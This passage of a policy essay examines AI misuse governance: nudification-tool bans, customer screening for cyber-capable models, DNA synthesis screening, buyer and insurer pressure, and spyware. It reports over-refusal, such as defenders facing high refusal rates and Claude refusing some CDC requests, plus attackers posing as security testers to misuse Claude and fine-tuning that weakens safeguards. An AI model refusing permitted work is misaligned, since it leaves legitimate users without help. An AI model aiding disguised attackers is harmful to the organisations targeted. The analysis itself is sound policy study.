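AlgorithmWatch's *Addition to the AI Act* (2026) supported the ban but asked legislators to protect legitimate uses and state clearly who is liable. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) reports the group's warning that holding open-source developers liable for every misuse by others would cripple independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. Open models also have privacy advantages. For example, a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' scans to another company.

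The EU chose a compromise. Developers of general image models must take reasonable and adequate measures against foreseeable misuse, including bypassing the safeguards without significant technical modification. Which corrections are reasonable after release depends partly on how the developer distributes the model. According to Koever, someone who deliberately alters an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the altered version.

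The AI Act's exemption for open-source software does not apply to banned systems. But it is unclear whether sharing weights alone counts as supplying a system (Alexandersson, *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, 2026). The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

It seems fair to hold whoever made the model harmful mainly responsible, but that person is often anonymous and abroad. Restricting new releases would not solve the problem for still images either, because capable models are already on many private computers. Restrictions could be more effective for capabilities that open models still lack, such as longer and more realistic video.

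### Traffic, revenue and victims

ISD found 181 websites that let users turn a photograph of a real person into a sexual image or video. Together they had about 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. In 2023 the research company Graphika counted 24 million visitors in a month to 34 providers. The market has probably grown since then, but the two lists are too different to show by how much.

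Other traffic figures have the same problem. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* put visits to ten leading sites at more than 10 million in October 2025, up 4 per cent in six months. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) gives more than 38 million for the ten most-visited sites in October 2026. ISD's top ten averaged nearly 54 million visits a month the previous winter, but its list includes general image editors with weak safeguards. All these figures are also modelled estimates.

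The tools are cheap. Most sites offer a few free images and then charge a dollar or less per image. One site claims to have paid over $2.6 million to people who referred customers, giving them up to 40 per cent of the revenue from each customer. If that is true, the referred customers alone spent at least $6.5 million.

The victims are overwhelmingly women. Shultz searched for 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU and found that websites depicted 138 women and nine men in sexual deepfakes or associated them with such images. These were one in 14 of the women and about one in 500 of the men. A later search for members of the European Parliament found matches for about one in six women, but this includes women whose names or portraits only appeared beside links to the tools. Shultz and colleagues found manipulated images of eight members still online, all women.

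Most victims are not politicians, and nobody has a reliable count of them. In the forum posts that ISD studied, some users asked for images of girlfriends, former partners or relatives. Many wanted to humiliate the woman, and one wanted to get a teacher sacked. Some insisted that the images could not be illegal because the naked body was not real. Legal warnings might therefore deter some users, as they may have deterred customers of attack-for-hire sites, but probably not those set on revenge.

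### Where the sites depend on other companies

The operators of these sites are hard to identify. ISD traced 14 companies behind them, and none was registered in a single country with transparent ownership. Many sites share operators, who can redirect users to a spare address if one goes down. But the operators rely on ordinary businesses to find and serve their customers. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* found the same reliance in an earlier sample of 85 sites.

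| Control point | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Hosting and delivery | Two companies served about three quarters of ISD's 181 sites |
| Sign-in | 53 of Indicator's 85 sites let users sign in with a Google account |
| Search engines | 25% of visits to ISD's ten largest sites |
| Social media and display adverts | About 6% of visits to the same ten sites |
| App stores | About 40% of the top results for relevant searches could undress women in April 2026 |
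| Payment companies | Many sites displayed familiar card brands, but some card payments went through cryptocurrency businesses |

ISD found no evidence that the mainstream payment companies knew about these uses. It thinks a few infrastructure companies could disrupt a large share of the sites by acting together. One company acting alone would achieve less, because the sites run on standard software that operators can quickly move to another host.

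More than half of the visits to the ten largest sites came from people who went there directly. Removing search results and adverts would not stop these visitors, but it would make the sites harder for new users to find. The British adverts against attack-for-hire sites may have worked similarly, by discouraging newcomers.

### Which laws are in force

| Law | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
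|---|---|---|
| UK Sexual Offences Act 2003, as amended | Sharing intimate images without consent, including deepfakes, or threatening to | In force |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Creating or requesting such images of adults | In force since 6 February 2026 |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Supplying nudification tools; removal of reported images within 48 hours | Royal assent on 29 April 2026 |
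| US Take It Down Act 2025 | Publishing such images; removal within 48 hours of a report | In force; removal duty since May 2026 |
| Italian deepfake offence | Sharing harmful deepfakes, if the victim complains | In force since October 2025 |
| EU AI Act, as amended | Supplying the tools, or using AI to make the images | Ban applies since 2 December 2026 |

The act received royal assent in April, but parts of a British act can take effect later, so prosecutors may not yet be able to charge people who supply the tools.

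The EU's ban on nudification tools combines supply-side and demand-side levers. Suppliers may not sell a tool intended to make nudified images unless it can reliably collect and prove the consent of the person shown. They also may not sell a general tool that can foreseeably make such images and lacks adequate safeguards. Users break the rule only if they set out to make the banned images, so editing holiday photographs with a tool that lacks safeguards does not break it. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

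The ban probably does not also apply to private individuals, although Alexandersson writes that it does. The AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. National criminal law is likely to matter more for a person who makes an image at home. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise the sharing of sexual deepfakes.

### Have the laws reduced the harm?

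Shultz's search of parliaments comes closest to measuring the effect of specific deepfake laws. Politicians in countries with such laws were no less likely to appear in the results than those in other countries. He interprets this as a failure to enforce the laws rather than a flaw in them.

His data cannot separate the two. Some of the laws were very new, and old images stay online after a law changes. People in one country can also make images of politicians in another, and countries with a worse problem may legislate sooner. The result is still a reason not to assume that a new offence protects anyone. Even after one website was seized, Google still listed 47 records from it more than a month later.

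The EU's ban is too new to judge. On its first day, Mantzarlis and his colleague Benjamin Shultz could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites from Germany and Italy. To avoid harming anyone, they tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a nonexistent person. No site rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The sites mostly asked users to tick a box saying they had consent, which is hardly reliable proof.

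The woman in the picture was not real, so the test did not show that any site had broken the law. This suggests regulators will need to see how the sites process photographs, or test them with pictures that real people have donated for the purpose.

National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement. In June, one of them said the practical arrangements were "not yet fully defined", according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. Fines will be hard to collect from operators nobody can find, so pressure on intermediaries may matter more. The European Commission has demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they stop nudification apps from spreading, Benton (2026) reports in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*.

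### Getting companies to act

Australia got one provider to block Australian users without a new ban on nudification tools. In September 2025, its online safety regulator formally warned the British company that its services were breaking rules on child abuse material, with possible fines of up to A$49.5 million. The company introduced the block that November.

Its services had been getting about 100,000 visits a month from Australia, out of tens of millions across the market, so it probably lost little by leaving. The EU accounts for about a sixth of visits to the ten largest sites, so operators have more reason to stay there. Nobody has shown whether the block reduced the number of images made in Australia or just sent users to other sites.

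**App stores** have removed many tools, though only after outsiders reported them. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in images. The stores deleted most of them. When the group searched again in April, it found apps with a combined 483 million downloads and more than $122 million in lifetime revenue, according to eWeek's *Apple, Google Face Scrutiny as ‘Nudify’ Apps Hit 483M Downloads*. Many of these downloads were probably for harmless editing, so the total does not show how often people misused the apps.

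ISD found nudification apps in both the Apple and Google app stores in March, but by June the same search terms returned none. This measures a change in how easily people can find the tools, not in how many images they make. Removing apps based on their descriptions also misses tools that go by other names. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores and found that 109 could make sexual deepfakes. Requiring the apps to block nude output would address the capability itself, and most users would lose nothing.

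**Advertising** bans have been harder to enforce. Meta prohibits adverts for nudification tools, but Indicator found more than 25,000 of them on Meta's platforms in 2025. Mantzarlis found Meta still running adverts for the company behind one of the sites on the day the EU's ban took effect.

Payment companies have less power over nudification tools than they had over commercial CSAM sites in 2006. An operator who loses card payments can take cryptocurrency, and free trials often let users make a first image without paying. Refusing to process payments should still reduce revenue and deter some casual customers, as PayPal's withdrawal did with attack-for-hire sites, but nobody has measured this effect for nudification tools.

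Payment companies can also pressure the sites where people share models. In May 2025 one large site banned models of real people after payment companies objected to its content. The news site 404 Media later found that users had saved copies and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another host. The ban may have made the models harder for newcomers to find, but many remained available.

Grok is the clearest case of a supplier fixing its own service. X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added safeguards against undressing people on 14 January. ISD counted more than 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance between November 2025 and the start of April 2026. Most were posted between late December and 11 January. ISD found about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, when Grok appeared to have stopped complying.

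Requests were probably already falling before the second set of safeguards, and fading news coverage may explain part of the drop. More importantly, Grok apparently stopped producing the images for people who still asked. ISD did not track whether those people moved to another tool.

All of these measures target services, so they don't affect people who run an open-weight model at home. ISD found forum users doing this with free software. How much this matters depends on how many people are willing to set up a model themselves. The heavy traffic to ready-made sites suggests that most users prefer convenience, so action against services could prevent a lot of abuse even if skilled users continue.

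### AI-generated images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. The figure covers only what its analysts found, but better detection alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase. UNICEF reported in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. That estimate comes from surveys, so it includes images that no hotline or police force saw.

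Reports from technology companies are a poorer guide. The American clearinghouse for CSAM received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, but most came from Amazon and concerned suspected abuse images found in data it had gathered to train AI, not images made by AI.

Newly generated images are also harder to detect. Each one is a new file, so hash matching misses it, and companies have to use classifiers, which make more mistakes.

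Since the 1990s, British law has treated realistic artificial images of child abuse much like photographs, including in possession cases. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce such images. The EU's ban covers AI systems that generate CSAM as well as those that make sexual images of adults.

American law is less settled. Altering a picture of a real child to make it sexual is a federal crime, but the 2002 Supreme Court ruling gives wholly artificial images more protection. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images at home but let charges of producing and distributing them go ahead. The government appealed the dismissal.

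The argument that punishing possession shrinks the market is weak for wholly artificial images, because someone who generates one in private pays no producer and no child has to take part. A ban could increase demand for real images if artificial ones would otherwise replace them, as the Supreme Court expected in 2002. It would reduce viewers' interest in abuse if artificial images strengthen that interest. There is no good evidence about which effect is larger.

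Other reasons for banning possession are stronger. Many AI images show a real child, often taken from an ordinary photograph, and that child is harmed whether or not anyone pays. Some people also train models on images of past victims, using records of their abuse to make new abuse images. Realistic fakes can also divert police from helping real children to searching for children who do not exist. This last reason applies even to wholly artificial images, and it gets stronger as they become more realistic.

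The market argument may apply better to the tools. People who make customised models want customers or admirers, and ISD found forum users praising those who produced sexual deepfakes for others. Deterring people from collecting such models could shrink that audience. A possession offence is also one of the few levers that still apply to a file on a private computer, though police will usually find the file only if they already have another reason to investigate its owner.

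## Does screening customers stop misuse?

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can choose who uses it. It can check applicants' identities, give trusted users more access than the public gets, watch for misuse and close accounts. Customer screening of this kind is a mixed lever, like export controls.

Developers have gone furthest with screening in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need the same skills. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research, to a few approved customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used it to write working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. That list would help criminals as much as it would help the kernel's maintainers fix their code.

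### What screening needs

A supplier can screen only the people who have to come to it for access. Once someone steals or publishes a model's weights, or a customer resells access, the supplier no longer knows who the users are.

The supplier also needs a way to tell good customers from bad. A passport shows who someone is but not what they intend to do. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 20 of them are malicious. A check that rejects 15 of the 20, and wrongly rejects 3 per cent of the honest applicants, turns away about 300 honest people, or 20 for every attacker it rejects. The other five attackers get in, and the model will refuse them less often than it refuses the public. Identity checks may still deter some of those five from misusing the model, because the police could find them.

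Finally, for screening to stop misuse, the people a supplier rejects must have no easy alternative. Suppose 40 out of 100 attackers would succeed with the best model and 20 with the best open-weight model. If screening keeps all 100 away from the best model and they all switch to the open-weight one, it prevents 20 successful attacks. If a later open-weight model would let 35 succeed, the same screening prevents only five. The benefit depends on how far the screened model is ahead of the open-weight models, and it shrinks as they improve unless the developer keeps improving its own model.

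### How AI developers choose their users

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict the cyber abilities of their public models and offer more to security professionals they have vetted.

| Programme | Who can get in | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals from some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Specialised cyber models; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
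| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Verified professionals, in three tiers | Fewer blocked requests, including from its strongest models |
| Google, Fairwind | Vetted defenders | Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber restrictions |

A customer's tier can greatly affect how many requests the models answer. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often its models answered advanced requests, such as how to bypass a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, answered 1.5 per cent of them without Blue access and 2.0 per cent with it. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available to Red customers, answered 95.0 per cent. Blue access removed the separate filters that screen requests, but the model itself still refused nearly all of them, so OpenAI had to train a different model that would answer.

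The test counts answers rather than successful attacks, but it still shows how much the top tier relies on vetting to prevent misuse, because the model would refuse few requests from a malicious customer who gained access.

OpenAI therefore checks more than identity. It monitors use, requires customers to confirm in writing that their work is authorised, and since September has required individual members to use hardware security keys. The keys matter because a thief would gain far more from an approved account than from an ordinary one. OpenAI also makes most customers cover third-party claims if someone uses their access to break the rules, which gives employers a reason to monitor their staff.

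These programmes began small. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 partners access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 (Davison, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, 2026). Netzwoche's *Anthropic öffnet Mythos für 150 weitere Organisationen* (2026) reports that the company later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding its programme to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams, though these figures were targets.

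In its August 2025 safety documentation for GPT-5, OpenAI similarly announced a less restricted version for vetted life scientists working in fields such as biodefence.

Vetted access is also meant to give defenders a head start, so it is one way to use Toner's adaptation buffer. The head start helps only if defenders fix the flaws they find. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing's partners had uncovered many flaws but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

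### Catching misusers after they get in

Most customers of AI companies never go through this vetting, so developers also look for misuse among ordinary accounts. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of misusers since February 2024.

Monitoring can detect misuse without preventing all of the harm, as a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows. The company concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The attackers posed as security professionals doing authorised tests. Anthropic investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts as it found them and warned the affected organisations.

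Monitoring ended that campaign, but only after some victims had lost data. Without it, nobody might have connected the attacks at all.

Closing accounts is less effective against someone who can keep opening new ones. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Totals like this are as hard to interpret as counts of CSAM reports.

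### The attacks of autumn 2026

The vetted programmes had been running for months when AI-assisted attacks began to rise. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in late September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet seen a comparable increase in attacks.

By 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September. It attributed the attacks' speed, scale and low cost largely to widely available attack software, which guides an AI model through the steps of a break-in. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) quotes the agency saying that attackers combined this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to a model without its developer's permission.

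On 5 December the FBI warned of largely automated campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. The campaigns began by October at the latest, according to the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that the US cyber agency CISA had responded to "numerous" such attacks. None of these statements gives a total, so the size of the rise is unclear.

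Screening cannot stop misuse of the open models, because nobody has to apply to use them. The attack software is just as hard to withdraw. A code-hosting site removed one widely used program on 8 October. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reported a count of 8,427 control panels for that program visible online between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate security testers, as ThreatRoundup's summary of the article notes, but the removal did not stop people from setting up new copies.

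Illegal reselling is easier to address. A reseller may look like one customer to the developer while serving hundreds of strangers. OpenAI forbids approved customers to resell or share their access, but the ban does not help it identify violators. Because the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can look for accounts with unusual patterns of use and close them. Resellers can then open new accounts, much as attack-for-hire sellers move to new web addresses, although stronger identity checks would make each new account more expensive.

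The rise in attacks does not prove that screening customers for the strongest models failed. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Attackers did not need a model like GPT-6 Cyber to exploit those weaknesses, so keeping it from them could not have made much difference. Screening may have prevented more serious attacks, but there is no way to count attacks that did not happen.

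The stakes are higher for the newest models. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. Screening can keep this level of skill from many attackers until an open model matches it. To defend against skills that open models already have, organisations need to fix their own systems.

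### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have screened customers for much longer than AI developers have. Customers send a genetic sequence, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. A careful supplier checks the sequence against those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks that the customer is a real laboratory with a good reason to want the DNA. A vaccine institute may routinely order a sequence that would be alarming if an unknown buyer ordered it.

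A DNA company has better information than an AI developer. The order shows exactly what the customer wants to make, while a question about a software flaw reads the same whoever asks it. The company also has a delivery address, and a buyer it rejects cannot download the DNA instead. This makes DNA screening a useful second barrier if an AI model has already helped someone with a dangerous design.

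The main weakness of screening is that it has mostly been voluntary. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, requires its members to screen both orders and customers, and estimates that they have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. But a malicious buyer needs only one supplier outside the group. Screening also costs money, so a company that skips it can charge less.

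In April 2024 the White House set out rules requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. This was a demand-side lever, but it did not cover private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

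Tests have found serious gaps in customer screening. In an FBI-approved exercise, Rey Edison and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The fragments were harmless on their own and legal to sell, but the result suggests that many of the suppliers would not have noticed a malicious buyer who took some care.

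Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. The researchers tested this only on computers and told the software's makers before publishing. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Suppliers can install such an update as soon as it is ready.

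Two other gaps would remain even if every supplier had perfect software. Suppliers seldom share information about suspicious customers, though a law could require them to share warnings. Some laboratories also now make short pieces of DNA on their own machines. To close that gap, governments would have to regulate the machines' makers, who could screen buyers and build checks into the equipment.

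### Privacy, exclusion and power

Identity checks require people to trust AI companies and their contractors with sensitive information. Anthropic asks for a government identity document and a live selfie to unlock some features, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. Monitoring is a further problem for security testers, who often handle clients' secrets. An earlier version of Anthropic's rules for vetted access required customers to let the company retain their data. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access for customers who wanted it to keep no records. Monitoring is hard without records, so some loss of privacy seems unavoidable. Companies could reduce this loss by keeping records briefly and using them only to investigate misuse.

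Screening also keeps out people with good reasons to apply. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from leading models. Experiences of vetting vary. In a case described by AppSec Santa (2026), Anthropic's safeguards blocked a researcher's request in the morning, and the company approved the researcher's application that afternoon. A user who posted *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* on OpenAI's forum passed the identity check but could not get access, and support staff could not explain why. Two anecdotes are weak evidence of how often either happens, but giving reasons and allowing appeals would take the companies little effort.

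Independent researchers cannot apply for OpenAI's top tier, however skilled they are. Organisations are easier to verify and to sue. But volunteers maintain much of the free software that everyone depends on, and small hospitals and water companies may have no security team to fill in an application. OpenAI has tried to address part of this problem by committing $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026).

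Someone still has to decide who is trustworthy, and at present the companies do. OpenAI wrote in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised objective criteria. In September it offered access to the government of Ukraine, which faces constant Russian cyberattacks. Few of Ukraine's allies would object to that choice, but a private company made it and could have refused.

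The companies also have a commercial interest in these decisions. Shao reports that OpenAI sees security products as an important way to win business customers, and some firms that apply for access may be its competitors. A government could require developers to publish their criteria, explain refusals and submit to outside audits, without deciding each application itself. It could also issue a credential for security researchers that every developer would accept. Applicants would then not have to submit the same documents to several companies, but the government would have a list of people with advanced hacking tools and the power to remove someone from it.

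## Can buyers and deployers make AI safer?

Although suppliers can screen their customers, customers still decide whom to buy from, and most have no wish to harm anyone. Governments, hospitals and banks spend heavily on AI. If they refused to buy unsafe products, developers would have a commercial reason to make safer ones.

### When buyers will pay for safety

Buyers can improve safety only if they can tell a safer product from a riskier one, bear some of the harm themselves, and have enough spending power to change what suppliers offer. Buyers who bear none of the harm have little reason to pay more for a safer product.

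Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI systems that decide which patients a doctor sees first. The safer one costs $100,000 a year more and prevents $600,000 of expected harm. If patients bear 90 per cent of that harm, the safer system saves the hospital only $60,000, so it buys the cheaper one. It would switch if it had to bear more than a sixth of the harm. Even then, it would need to know which system was safer, and it couldn't rely on the vendors' claims because both would say theirs was.

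The Pentagon can find out more about an AI company and its models than most buyers can. It spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing the company for classified work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version of Anthropic's Claude before using it. A small business can't do this vetting and testing, so it has to rely on certificates or on standards that bigger buyers set.

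Even the Pentagon is a modest customer for a leading developer. Its 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years. In February 2026 Anthropic put its annual revenue at about $14 billion, so the contract averaged less than 1 per cent of that per year. A government buyer therefore has much more influence if other buyers copy its terms.

### Government purchasing rules

The White House budget office issued two memos on AI in April 2025. The first directs federal agencies to test "high-impact" systems, those that play a main part in decisions about people's rights or safety, before using them. Agencies must also assess the systems' effects, monitor the systems and stop using any that fall short. The second memo covers purchases, mostly those made from October 2025 onward. It bars suppliers from training public models on the government's private data without consent,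 and directs agencies to avoid depending on one supplier.

A third memo, issued in December 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Supporters see this as a check on biased products, while critics fear that officials will use it to favour their own politics. Purchasing rules push vendors towards whatever the government of the day wants from AI, whether or not that is safety.

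The European Commission published model contract terms for public buyers of AI in March 2025, but buyers do not have to use them.

These rules all describe what agencies should do, but there is little evidence yet of how they have changed products. The best evidence that public purchasing can influence a wider market comes from construction. Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet a green standard. Private developers in those cities then sought green certification more often than developers in similar cities without such a policy. But AI safety has no equivalent of green certification that buyers widely trust.

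### Insurers

An insurer that pays for AI accidents has a reason to charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them. It could also require customers to take precautions, such as testing their chatbots or having staff approve large payments.

So far, some of the insurance industry has moved towards excluding AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers were asking regulators for permission to do so. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. Insurers have few past claims on which to base prices, and they fear that one faulty model could cause thousands of customers to make claims at once.

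An insurance exclusion can make a large company more careful, because it would have to pay for accidents itself. A small company might go bankrupt instead and leave its victims without compensation.

A few specialist insurers sell AI cover, and one start-up links its cover to an audit against its own safety standard. This is closer to the theory, but the products are too new to have a track record. Cyber insurance has existed for much longer, and RUSI, a British think tank, concluded in 2021 that it had done less to improve companies' security than policymakers had hoped.

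### Legal duties on deployers

A law can give deployers a reason to care about harm to other people. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the systems and keep their logs for at least six months. They must also monitor the systems and report serious incidents. Deployers can't easily do this without clear instructions and usable logs, so the duties should lead them to prefer suppliers that provide both. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed most of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

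Colorado has both delayed and reduced its requirements. Its 2024 act would have required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that researchers have at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which are incompatible with each other. A company trying to buy a "fair" hiring tool would first have to choose a definition.

In May 2026 Colorado replaced the act with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the compulsory risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Companies will instead have to tell people when an automated system plays a significant part in an important decision about them, explain unfavourable results, and let them correct wrong data and ask for human review. This should help individuals challenge mistakes, but it puts less pressure on companies to look for a safer product.

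Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that deploy certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Deployers can easily avoid a duty when they judge for themselves whether it applies. This law lets employers do that, so outsiders can't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it.

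### Customers who change the model

Many business customers modify a model before they use it. A bank might train one further on its own letters to customers, a process called fine-tuning. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) call anyone who modifies another organisation's model a downstream developer.

These changes can undo safety work that the buyer paid for. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. Modifications can also make a model more capable. In another study they cite, most of the techniques tested improved scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. A modified model could therefore match one that took far more compute to train, which further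 weakens laws that rely on compute thresholds.

There are already many downstream developers. One Microsoft service that lets customers modify OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year, though some may not have modified a model. Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with the risk.

| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
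|---|---|---|
| Duties on downstream developers | The regulator can act against whoever made the model riskier | Covers thousands of organisations, many of them small or unable to see how the original model works |
| Duties on the original developer | Covers a few well-resourced companies, many of which already monitor or restrict changes | Often impractical for open-weight models, and may lead developers to forbid useful changes |
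| Clearer liability or voluntary guidance | Adds no new regulatory regime | Victims may be unable to prove who was careless, and small firms may ignore guidance |

Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance for everyone and duties on the original developer, who would have to consider likely modifications when assessing a model's risks. The guidance is partly a demand-side lever because it advises downstream developers to choose models whose makers supply technical documentation and accept incident reports.

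They would add duties for downstream developers only if harm continued. The duties would apply only to developers who modified an already regulated model and either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had another reason to think they had created an unacceptable risk. These developers would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable. The bank in the example would probably be exempt, but a company that removed a model's refusals would not.

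This seems a sensible way to spare small businesses, but it has two gaps. The bank might weaken a safeguard without knowing it, and someone who modifies a model to commit crimes will not register. Duties on the original developer cannot close the second gap once the weights are public. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that verified cases of harm from modified models were "surprisingly scarce" in 2025, which is a reason to collect better evidence before extending the rules.

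### Governments that buy spyware

Commercial spyware gives its buyer secret access to someone's phone. Its makers sell mainly to governments, so limits on government buyers should affect most of the market. But a government that spies on journalists or political opponents bears little of the harm, so it has little reason to avoid the product.

The United States had its own reason to act, since officials said in 2023 that spyware had targeted, or was suspected of targeting, at least 50 American government employees overseas. That March, President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had used to abuse human rights. Because the order still allowed agencies to buy other spyware, vendors that wanted American contracts had a reason to drop abusive customers.

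The US also acted on the supply side, restricting American exports to two Israeli spyware makers in 2021 and to a group of companies based in Europe in 2023. It imposed financial sanctions on the European group in 2024.

These measures were disruptive. One of the Israeli companies was soon in serious financial trouble, although it already had heavy debts. The security company Recorded Future saw activity linked to the European group fall after the 2024 sanctions and public exposure of its methods, but by that September it reported that the group's servers were back. Other governments were still willing to buy spyware, and American investors kept funding the industry. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, counted 31 American investors in spyware companies in data up to 2024, more than from any other country.

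American policy has since become less strict. The US immigration enforcement agency signed a $2 million contract with another spyware vendor in September 2024. The Biden administration paused the contract to check whether it complied with the order, and the Trump administration let it go ahead in August 2025. That December, the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people connected to the European group.

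Britain and France have tried to recruit more buyers through the Pall Mall Process, which they launched in February 2024. More than 20 states endorsed its code of practice in April 2025. The code asks governments to control their own use of spyware and to favour responsible vendors, but it is voluntary. Israel, where several leading vendors were founded, was not among the first states to endorse it.

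A large government buyer can make abuse more expensive for a vendor, but the pressure weakens if other governments keep buying or the buyer changes its mind.

### When the buyer wants fewer safeguards

Buyers also want capable and cheap products, and a model that refuses their requests is less useful to them. Their complaints about refusals are sometimes justified. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the standard commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic helped adapt the model to the agency's work. But pressure from buyers to reduce refusals can also lead developers to remove safeguards that protect other people.

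The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic refused to accept the term.

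On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

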